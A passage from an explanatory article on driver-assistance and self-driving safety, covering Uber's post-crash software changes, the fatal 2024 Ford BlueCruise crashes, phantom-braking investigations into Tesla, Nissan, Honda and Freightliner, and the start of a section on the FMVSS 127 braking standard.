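Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but its software still had no goal for a person crossing mid-block. A safety review comparing the training programme with the prediction rules could have found the mismatch.

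Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of making such comparisons. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the division had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety department, safety manager or formal safety plan. According to an internal email quoted in Sherman (2018), a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February 2018. Uber's records list 37 incidents over 18 months, a much lower rate, so the email's figure may include minor damage or damage to cars that people were driving.

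The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of how to assign responsibility for AI accidents, records that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

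### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and changed the rules that had failed:

- The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed.
- It treated crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber shortened the delay in stages before removing it, to see how each step affected false alarms.
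- It braked in an emergency even if this could only make the crash less severe.
- It could increase braking at up to 20 m/s³, four times the old limit.

Volvo's AEB now stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. It also put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) adds that Uber shortened the software's reaction time and redesigned it to consider many possible outcomes when others' actions were uncertain.

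Uber then ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. The company told investigators that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake with more than four seconds left. Uber said this would have prevented the crash. However, the company ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied in detail. The new software also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each new rule contributed or how the software would handle a different mistake.

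Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This is only weak evidence about false alarms at the higher speeds it had tested in Tempe. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph, compared with 29 m at Tempe speeds, so it can wait much longer for better measurements before it has to brake hard.

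In 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). By June 2026 it was investing $500 million in another self-driving company, Nuro, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026).

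## Stopped cars on the motorway: the Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Both cars in NHTSA's 2016 track tests avoided a stopped car in every run, but avoiding one is much harder at motorway speed. On 24 February and 3 March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stopped cars at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) without braking, and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways as long as they watch the road.

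The NTSB and NHTSA investigated the crashes and found that Ford had programmed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above a set speed.

### Why radar confuses stopped cars with signs

A moving radar measures the same closing speed for a stopped car, a sign and a bridge straight ahead. An object to the side closes slightly more slowly, at *v* cos *θ*, where *v* is the radar's speed and *θ* is the object's angle from the direction of travel. At 74 mph (33.1 m/s), a sign 4 degrees to the side closes only 0.08 m/s more slowly than a stopped car straight ahead.

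The software therefore has to rely on position, but many car radars measure direction much less precisely than distance. Suppose a radar can separate two objects at the same distance only if they are at least 4 degrees apart. At 150 m, it merges objects that are up to 10.5 m apart, which is almost three lanes. It can separate objects one lane apart only within about 52 m, but a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 78 m to stop from 74 mph.

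Height causes the same difficulty. From 150 m away, a bridge 5 m above the road appears less than 2 degrees higher than an object on the road, and many car radars measure height poorly or not at all.

Traffic moving in the same direction is much easier to pick out, because the car approaches it more slowly than it approaches a bridge. Software can therefore discount stationary echoes without losing moving vehicles. The NTSB notes in its final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

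The camera then has to confirm the vehicle, and at night it may not find the outline in time.

Discounting echoes from stationary objects prevents a lot of false braking. Suppose a car passes one bridge or large sign per kilometre, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a stopped car. Someone who drives 20,000 km a year would experience two false brakings in that time. A fleet of 129,000 such cars, roughly the number NHTSA investigated, would experience more than 250,000 a year.

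### How early the car has to brake

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the object ahead is stationary, the closing speed is also *v*. Dividing the distance by *v* gives the shortest time to contact at which braking can still prevent a collision:

*T = v/(2a)*

The required time grows in proportion to speed, so a fixed time limit works only up to a certain speed. With a two-second limit and braking at 7 m/s², that speed is 2 × 7 × 2 = 28 m/s, or about 63 mph.

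| Speed | Distance covered in 2 s | Needed to stop at 7 m/s² | Needed to stop at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 m | 9 m (0.8 s) | 21 m (1.9 s) |
| 45 mph | 40 m | 29 m (1.4 s) | 67 m (3.4 s) |
| 62 mph | 55 m | 55 m (2.0 s) | 128 m (4.6 s) |
| 74 mph | 66 m | 78 m (2.4 s) | 182 m (5.5 s) |

*Calculated for a level road and brakes that respond instantly. The times in brackets are times to contact.*

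If a car travelling at 74 mph starts braking automatically two seconds before contact, it needs 12 m more than it has to avoid the collision. Braking would still cut the impact speed to about 29 mph. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data that estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

The braking in the last column is closer to that of ordinary cruise control, which should slow the car without alarming anyone. At 3 m/s², the software would have to recognise a stopped car from 182 m away, where a coarse radar is least able to identify what is in the lane.

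### The speed limit in Ford's cruise control

Ford dealt with this by adding a threshold rule. In simplified form:

```
if vehicle ahead has never been seen moving:
    if own speed >= 62 mph:
        cruise control does not slow down
    else:
        cruise control slows down if the sensors confirm a hazard
```

NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) states that Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to reported stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or faster, because the sensors could falsely detect such objects at long distances. NTSB puts the restriction at speeds above 65 mph. Ford told NTSB investigators that the software might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and that unnecessary sudden braking would affect surrounding traffic. Both Mach-Es were travelling well above either threshold.

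Ford's limit is close to the 63 mph at which a two-second trigger stops being enough, but this seems to be a coincidence. Ford said it set the limit because of false detections, and the limit applied to the cruise control, not to the emergency brake.

The rule counted a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors had never registered it as moving, much like the "was moving" flag that several teams used in the 2007 robot race. The restriction therefore covered a car that had already stopped when the sensors first detected it, but not one that braked to a halt while the Ford was tracking it.

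The exception was hard for drivers to discover. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash warning or avoidance system, but did not mention that it ignored stationary vehicles above a certain speed. A driver who was used to the car slowing down for stopped traffic in town had little reason to expect it to do nothing at 70 mph. Among 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash, NHTSA found a trend of complaints that the cruise control had failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles. Drivers often described this as unexpected, and either they had to brake hard or the automatic emergency braking activated.

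Above the cruise-control limit, only the emergency brake could still brake for a stopped car. According to the manual, it could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But it needed the combined radar and camera data to reach the highest level on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency brakes to reach sufficient confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night.

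### San Antonio: a clear view and a missing record

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane, and the Ford hit it from behind at 74.7 mph. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not determine why the car had stopped.

The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. An attentive driver could have seen it from about 400 m away, or 12 seconds before impact. A witness driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. She estimated that the collision followed 5 to 15 seconds later, so her car was probably not blocking the Ford's view of the Honda during the final seconds.

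The module that should have stored the radar and camera detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact had cut the module's power. Data from two other modules show that emergency braking was enabled but that the car never requested braking. It remains unknown whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence.

### Philadelphia: detection 0.4 seconds before impact

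The second crash, which is better documented, happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

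The Ford's module stored the last two seconds before impact, including what the combined radar and camera data showed about the vehicle ahead.

| Time before impact | Vehicle in the combined data | Distance | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Moving | 71 m | 4.65 m to the right |
| 1.8 s | Moving | 71 m | 5.05 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | | |
| 0.4 s | Stationary | 15 m | 0.45 m to the left |
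| 0.2 s | Stationary | 8 m | 0.75 m to the left |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The logged time to contact was 7.3 seconds at 71 m, so the gap was closing at about 9.7 m/s. The Ford was travelling at 31.8 m/s, which puts the Genesis at about 22 m/s, or 49 mph. The Genesis was already in the next lane and slightly past the Elantra, which was about 64 m from the Ford and did not appear in the data.

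The car first detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0. The camera system did not register a threat in the two seconds before impact. The NTSB therefore considers it most likely that only the radar detected the Elantra, and that the software did not treat this as sufficient for emergency braking. As in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, braking required the camera and radar to agree. The car sent a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module did not record whether the driver received it.

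The camera had a usable view of the Elantra before then. A picture from one second before impact, when the Elantra was about 30 m away, shows it in the lane with what looks like a person beside it. The saved pictures are only 160 by 120 pixels, but a human viewer can recognise the car in them.

By the time the car detected the Elantra, braking would have helped little. Full braking at 7 m/s² from 15 m away would have reduced the impact speed only to about 64 mph. If the car had detected the Elantra two seconds before impact, the same braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

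This also limits how much of the crash can be blamed on the cruise-control rule. Even if Ford had removed the rule's speed limit, the cruise control would have had no stationary vehicle to respond to until 0.4 seconds before impact. However, the published log covers the camera and the combined data, not the radar by itself. The radar may have received earlier echoes from the Elantra that the software discarded.

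Speed mattered more clearly, because a curve and a slight crest in the road hid the Elantra until it was about 160 m away. Braking gently at 3 m/s², the car would have needed about 168 m to stop from 71 mph, so it could not have stopped comfortably in time even with perfect sensors. From 45 mph it would have needed 67 m. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the warning and emergency brake would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

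### What the drivers were doing

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the navigation screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three short glances. He had received two alerts to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

The camera that monitored him also relied on a threshold rule. It gave an alert after he looked away for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds could restart the count. A driver could therefore avoid alerts indefinitely by glancing up for 0.2 seconds just before each five-second limit, watching the road about 4% of the time. His last three glances lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout.

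Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses a stricter rule. It counts a driver as distracted if they look away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after they look at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so this rule would probably have produced another alert.

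In Philadelphia, the monitoring system classified the driver as looking at the road for the full five seconds before impact. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another person to sit in the same position in a Mach-E and look at a phone there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

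The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

In both crashes, the driver and the car failed at the same time. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford's research in 2018 and 2019 found that some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings. Ford said it improved the displays and alerts before release, and that later research found no sign of confusion.

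### The two investigations and Ford's reply

The NTSB adopted its findings on 31 March 2026. It named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and attributed this partly to overreliance on the automation. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed speeding and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

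That function could read speed limits from signs and maps, but BlueCruise worked without it. Drivers could set the function to allow up to 20 mph above the limit, which would still have allowed 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB asked Ford to choose tolerances that account for what the car's systems can do, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. Drivers could switch emergency braking off, although neither driver in these crashes had.

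The board concluded that the cars' emergency brakes probably could not have prevented the crashes. A new federal braking standard will cover stopped vehicles at these speeds. The board also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial automation based on what the whole system can do. Ford's hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph, and its hands-on mode worked up to 113 mph.

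NHTSA had opened its own investigation in April 2024, after receiving reports of the two crashes. In January 2025 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis of an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had identified 32 crashes across these cars and other Ford models with similar systems. Besides the two fatal crashes, four were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. According to the agency, the difficulty of detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes under investigation.

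In June 2025 NHTSA asked Ford to give the engineering reasons for every design choice that restricts braking according to speed or type of hazard, and to say which other limits it had considered (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). Ford (2025) sent its answers in August and amended some of them in September.

*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that Ford has repeatedly said BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and that emergency braking supplements the driver. After the NTSB's decision, the company told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". It also promised to consider the recommendations seriously.

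Ford's statement is compatible with the findings, since nothing shows that a part broke or that the software departed from its design. But the NTSB criticized the design itself. A cruise control working as intended at 70 mph can still fail to respond to a stopped car, and Ford sold it with a function that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that customers have driven more than half a billion miles with it. That mileage is weak evidence of safety without a crash rate for comparable cars on the same roads. NTSB cites a study of Nissan and BMW models in which partial automation did not lower crash rates any further than warnings and emergency braking did. The study did not include Fords, and its results reflect how people actually drove, so it does not directly test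 Ford's claim about attentive drivers.

### Earlier crashes into emergency vehicles

Driver-assistance systems had shown similar weaknesses around stopped emergency vehicles before. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked in a motorway lane in Culver City, California, after the vehicle ahead changed lanes. The Tesla was travelling at only about 31 mph but had just a few seconds to detect the fire engine. In 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles at accident scenes, mostly after dark. It asked other carmakers for information about their systems. In its reply that November, Ford (2021) said it understood that the agency was not alleging a defect in any Ford vehicle.

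### Radar that measures height

Newer radars make it easier to tell cars from bridges. An imaging radar uses more antennas than an ordinary car radar and measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and closing speed. If it can separate objects one degree apart, then at 150 m it can separate objects about 2.6 m apart, which is enough to distinguish a stopped car from a bridge 5 m above the road. At 182 m, the distance for a gentle stop from 74 mph, it can separate objects about 3.2 m apart, which is still less than the width of a lane.

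With such measurements, fewer harmless objects look like stopped cars, so engineers can raise or remove the speed above which a car ignores stationary objects. A bridge pillar or a crash barrier on a bend can still look like a stopped car because it stands on the ground, and the software needs the lane's path to rule it out.

A height rule also has to account for the slope of the road. If the road ahead starts to climb at 2%, a stopped car 180 m away is up to 3.6 m higher than the approaching car. A rule that ignores everything more than 3 m above the radar would discard a car at that height.

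## Braking for nothing: the Tesla investigation of 2022 to 2026 and similar complaints

Ford stopped its cruise control from reacting to stationary objects at high speed because the car might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Vehicles from other manufacturers did brake for such objects, and thousands of owners complained. Between 2019 and 2026, NHTSA investigated false braking in Nissans, Hondas, Teslas, Volkswagens and Freightliner trucks. The Tesla case had by far the most reports, about 25,900, but none of them involved a crash.

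### How rare an error has to be

A braking system that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is wrong, the car brakes for nothing about once every 28 hours. Someone who drives 400 hours a year would experience this 14 times a year.

Real emergencies are much rarer. Suppose the same driver needs emergency braking once in ten years, or 4,000 hours of driving. In that time, the system makes 144 million decisions and brakes unnecessarily 144 times. Even if it never misses a real emergency, only one in 145 of its activations is useful.

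How much evidence the car needs before braking depends on how rare emergencies are and how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed emergency is 100 times as harmful as a false braking, the car should brake once the odds of a real emergency are better than 1 to 100. Without sensor data, the odds in a single decision are about 1 to 144 million, so the data must be 1.44 million times as likely in an emergency as in ordinary driving. Few drivers would accept 100 false stops for each useful one, so designers demand even stronger evidence before the car brakes hard, and Uber's one-second delay was a crude way to get it.

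Requiring stronger evidence before braking makes a car fail to brake for more real hazards. Suppose the software gives every measurement a danger score, and the car brakes when the score passes a limit. Scores average 0 for harmless scenes and 6 for real hazards, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Harmless scenes that pass the limit | Average time between false brakings | Real hazards that fall below the limit |
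|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 11% |
| 1 in 144 million | 4,000 hours | 37% |

*Invented scores, for a single decision at ten decisions a second.*

A hazard that falls below the threshold may exceed it a tenth of a second later, so the car often responds late rather than not at all. But at 74 mph, the car travels 3.3 m further with each extra decision.

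Waiting for several detections in a row before braking removes random errors with little downside, but it doesn't help much if the software misclassifies the same object every time. A bridge that looks like a stopped car in one measurement will probably look like one in the next. Many people who complain about false braking therefore name a particular place or kind of place.

### The Tesla slowdowns

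Complaints to NHTSA about Teslas braking on open roads began to increase in November 2021. The agency had received 99 by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

In the typical event described in NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², slightly more than the 3 m/s² of a gentle stop.

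These slowdowns happened only when the driver was using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance system. NHTSA treats them as separate from AEB, which also works when a person is driving and gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes. The agency's initial definition was wider, and its *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) also covered false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

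Tesla had switched from combined radar and camera data to cameras alone in mid-2021, a few months before the complaints increased. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched this change. Dropping the radar could have reduced false braking by removing the radar's own false alarms, which Musk had cited in 2016 as the reason for not relying on radar sooner. It could also have increased false braking, because the car no longer had a second sensor to check the camera against.

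Tesla's camera software relies largely on neural networks, so learned perception can also make a car brake for nothing. The software still needs a confidence threshold for braking, and the arithmetic of rare emergencies applies to that threshold too. The shadows may have been one cause, because a network may learn from its examples to look for something like the dark patch under a car, which the program in Mobileye's 2007 patent application used by day. NHTSA does not identify the cause.

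In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected slowing. NHTSA counted 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

Such a large drop suggests that the software improved, but complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. By early May 2022 the agency had 758 complaints, more than twice as many as in February, even though both updates were already out. Many of the new complaints may have described earlier events. Some owners may later have gotten used to the slowdowns or stopped using cruise control.

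The total of about 25,900 reports, including those that owners made to Tesla, amounts to one for every 27 cars. If owners drove each car 400 hours a year for four years, there was one report per 43,000 hours of driving. The slowdowns must have been more frequent than the reports, since few drivers report every one.

### Why NHTSA judged the hazard low

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, and announced the closure on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It had identified no collisions, the cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash. As with the Autopilot case in 2017, it added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

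A simple calculation supports the point about distance. Suppose the driver behind starts at the same speed and slows in exactly the same way, but *τ* seconds later. If the front car loses the speed Δ*v* in total, the gap between the two shrinks by at most

*Δv · τ*

The table assumes that the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds.

| Speed lost by the car in front | Largest loss of gap |
|---|---|
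| 5 mph | 3.4 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m |
| 20 mph | 13.4 m |
| 70 mph (full stop) | 47 m |

At 70 mph, a driver one second behind the car in front has a gap of 31 m, which is enough for any of the typical Tesla slowdowns but not for a full stop. A driver half a second behind has less than 16 m, which leaves almost no margin if the car in front slows by 20 mph. A heavy lorry that brakes more weakly than the car in front needs more room than the formula gives.

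The absence of reported crashes therefore depends partly on who was following and on how quickly drivers pressed the accelerator. Cummings argues that phantom braking puts people at risk from the vehicles behind. She cites figures in which rear-end collisions make up 56% of self-driving car crashes, compared with 28% for all vehicles. But a high share doesn't show that false braking caused these crashes, or that there were more of them per mile. A car that rarely hits others will also have a high share of crashes in which someone hits it from behind.

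In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the speed, duration and peak deceleration in 148 video clips that an earlier analysis had classified as false slowdowns, and for data on comparable 2023 and 2024 cars. The agency's closing summary includes neither the measurements nor a comparison with those cars, so outsiders can't tell how hard the worst slowdowns were.

Requiring more evidence before Tesla's system braked would have had risks as well as benefits. NHTSA was also investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, which was on about 2.4 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the suspected problem as a failure to detect that conditions had degraded the system and to warn the driver properly. The same cameras may show a false obstacle in bright sun and too little of the road in fog or glare.

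### When the emergency brake itself is wrong

NHTSA's other cases concern AEB, which can brake much harder than cruise control. The figures for the Nissan Rogue come from NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019), and those for Freightliner and Western Star trucks from NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). The totals for the Honda CR-V and Accord are as of April 2024 and come from CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*.

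| Vehicles | Number investigated | Reports | Reports of crashes | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (not AEB) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Nissan Rogue | 553,860 | 843 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 1.6 |
| Freightliner and Western Star | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 6.9 |

Report counts are hard to compare because manufacturers collect them differently and owners complain more when a problem is in the news. Even so, the lack of reported Tesla crashes is striking. Of the 1,294 complaints that Honda owners sent directly to NHTSA, 31 alleged a crash. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,182 complaints from Tesla owners would have alleged one. This supports NHTSA's view that the Tesla slowdowns were less dangerous than false emergency braking.

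The high share for trucks may partly reflect who reports, because a haulage company may not bother to report a truck that briefly slows down but will report a crash.

#### Nissan: rail crossings and metal bridges

The Nissan case began in March 2019, when the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, cited 87 complaints about the 2017 and 2018 Rogue in its *Petition for Defect Investigation* (2019). NHTSA opened an investigation that September. The reported injuries were limited to whiplash, bruising and similar harm.

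Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) tells dealers that the system may brake at certain rail crossings and metal overpasses because the software can mistake features of the road for obstacles. Steel reflects radar strongly, and a radar that measures height poorly may not distinguish steel in the road surface from steel overhead or on the back of a car.

In a complaint reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one Rogue owner said the car stopped on a rail crossing and that they got it moving before a train came. False braking on a crossing is dangerous even when no vehicle is following.

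Nissan's remedy was to reprogram the radar and driver-assistance software, which took about an hour. At first it offered the update only to owners who had noticed a problem and still had a warranty. In 2019 it extended the offer to about 583,000 cars but did not classify the campaign as a safety recall. NHTSA opened its case partly to judge whether Nissan's response was adequate, and the case still appears to be pending.

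Owners also sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court broke up ten class actions covering 14 Nissan models, Carrier Management (2024) reports. Drivers in these cases also described false braking in parking garages. The court objected that some members of the groups might never have experienced sudden braking. This objection arises because the errors are rare, so a fault in every car's software may cause sudden braking for only a few owners. *Nissan, Drivers Reach Deal To End Faulty Brake Claims* (Field, 2025) reports that Nissan and the drivers reached a settlement in principle in October 2025.

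#### Honda: from misunderstanding to software fault

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the Honda investigation, citing 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. By April 2024 the agency had reports of 93 injury incidents from all sources and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis.

Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the automatic brake and its limits. NHTSA noted that many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal. According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), Volkswagen also cited customer misunderstanding to explain 187 reports about the 2019 Atlas, although this model had the highest rate of such reports among comparable Volkswagens. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records that Honda gave this explanation again for the Insight and Passport, which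 had 475 reports and three alleged crashes.

A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If a fault depends on a certain bridge at a certain time of day, a test drive around the dealership will rarely trigger it. In an owner's complaint copied in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), for example, a 2021 Accord braked suddenly at two places in the owner's town where a bridge cast a dark shadow on the road, and once the car behind almost hit it.

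In July 2024 NHTSA asked Honda for the thresholds of each warning and braking stage, the required rate of false braking, and an explanation of how the software handles false tracks (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024)). In its *Product Update* (2026), Honda blamed "software programming issues" rather than misunderstanding, and told dealers to install new software in 2018 to 2020 Accords and most 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs.

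The bulletin describes this as a product update and covers fewer cars than the investigation, which includes both models up to 2022. The bulletin does not cover the 2021 Accord that braked for shadows. NHTSA's investigation appears to still be open.

#### Freightliner: overpasses and bends

NHTSA began investigating the trucks in May 2023 and moved to an engineering analysis in October 2025. The reports include 13 with alleged injuries and one with a death, though NHTSA says only that they may relate to the suspected defect. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck North America, says that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. A driver following with the same 1.5-second delay would end up less than 4 m closer to the truck.

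In some more severe cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Truckers told regulators that guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses had triggered the brakes. The driver in *NHTSA Complaint #11524587* reported that the vehicle briefly braked at full force under an overpass on an open road.

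Bends cause trouble because an object beside the road can be straight ahead of the truck. On a bend of radius *R*, a guardrail *s* metres to the outside of the truck's path lies straight ahead at a distance of about

*d = √(2Rs)*

With *R* = 500 m and *s* = 3 m, this is 55 m. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the truck is 2.2 seconds away from the guardrail, close to a typical two-second limit. Software that accounts for the road's curvature can rule out the guardrail, but it may underestimate the curvature just as the truck enters the bend. *NHTSA Complaint #11485792* describes a case that fits this geometry, in which a truck on a slight left-hand bend braked hard for about half a second in response to a vehicle stopped in a paved turnout.

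Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) advises truck owners to avoid one southbound motorway bridge near Louisville, where a feature of the road can trigger the brake. It advises drivers who use the bridge anyway to keep to the right-hand lane, where braking is least likely, or be ready to override the system. The northbound bridge has no such feature. Daimler asked the state to fix the road and said other manufacturers' systems were probably affected too.

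NHTSA's comparison of braking systems suggests that the road does not fully explain false braking. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, but trucks of the same models and years with the Wabco OnGuard system had a significantly lower rate of claims. The comparison does not show whether OnGuard recognises harmless objects better or brakes less readily, in which case it might also miss more real hazards.

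To separate these explanations, investigators need both error rates at each possible limit. In April 2026, with the case still open, NHTSA asked Daimler for any requirements that specify this relationship, which is plotted as a receiver operating characteristic curve, along with the system's thresholds and its methods for reducing false braking (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026)).

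### Drivers who switch the brake off

False braking does harm even when no one crashes, because drivers may stop using a system that could later save them. The Rogue owner whose car stopped on the rail crossing said the dealer had advised switching emergency braking off until new software arrived. Nissan instructed dealers to refuse if an owner who had lost confidence in the car asked Nissan to buy it back, because the update would improve emergency braking.

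It is unclear how many drivers switch the brake off, but even a small share would reduce the number of crashes it prevents. Suppose an emergency brake prevents 40% of rear-end crashes, the estimate NHTSA cited in 2017. If one driver in ten switches it off, and these drivers are otherwise typical, it prevents only 36% across all cars. A brake that activates less readily and prevents 38% would prevent more crashes overall if everyone left it on.

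*New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (Automotive News, 2024) reports that carmakers cite the risk of false braking to argue against stricter requirements for emergency brakes. Greg Brannon of the motorists' association AAA replied that consumers will have to accept an imperfect technology and that carmakers will have to improve it. More capable sensors could help, but they are expensive and will get cheaper only when manufacturers produce them in large numbers.

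## What braking tests measure and what they leave out

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires new cars, vans and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) to have automatic emergency braking and to pass tests of it. Manufacturers originally had until September 2029 to comply.

Most new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). In 2016, 20 manufacturers voluntarily committed to installing it, and *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that they have now met the last part of that commitment, for heavier pickups and vans. But NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which explains the 2024 rule, notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries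 happen above 25 mph (40 km/h), and the commitment covered only lower speeds.

### What the standard requires

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires the car to brake automatically at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 73 km/h (45 mph). The track tests, in which the car must avoid all contact, cover a narrower range of speeds.

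| Ahead of the car | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
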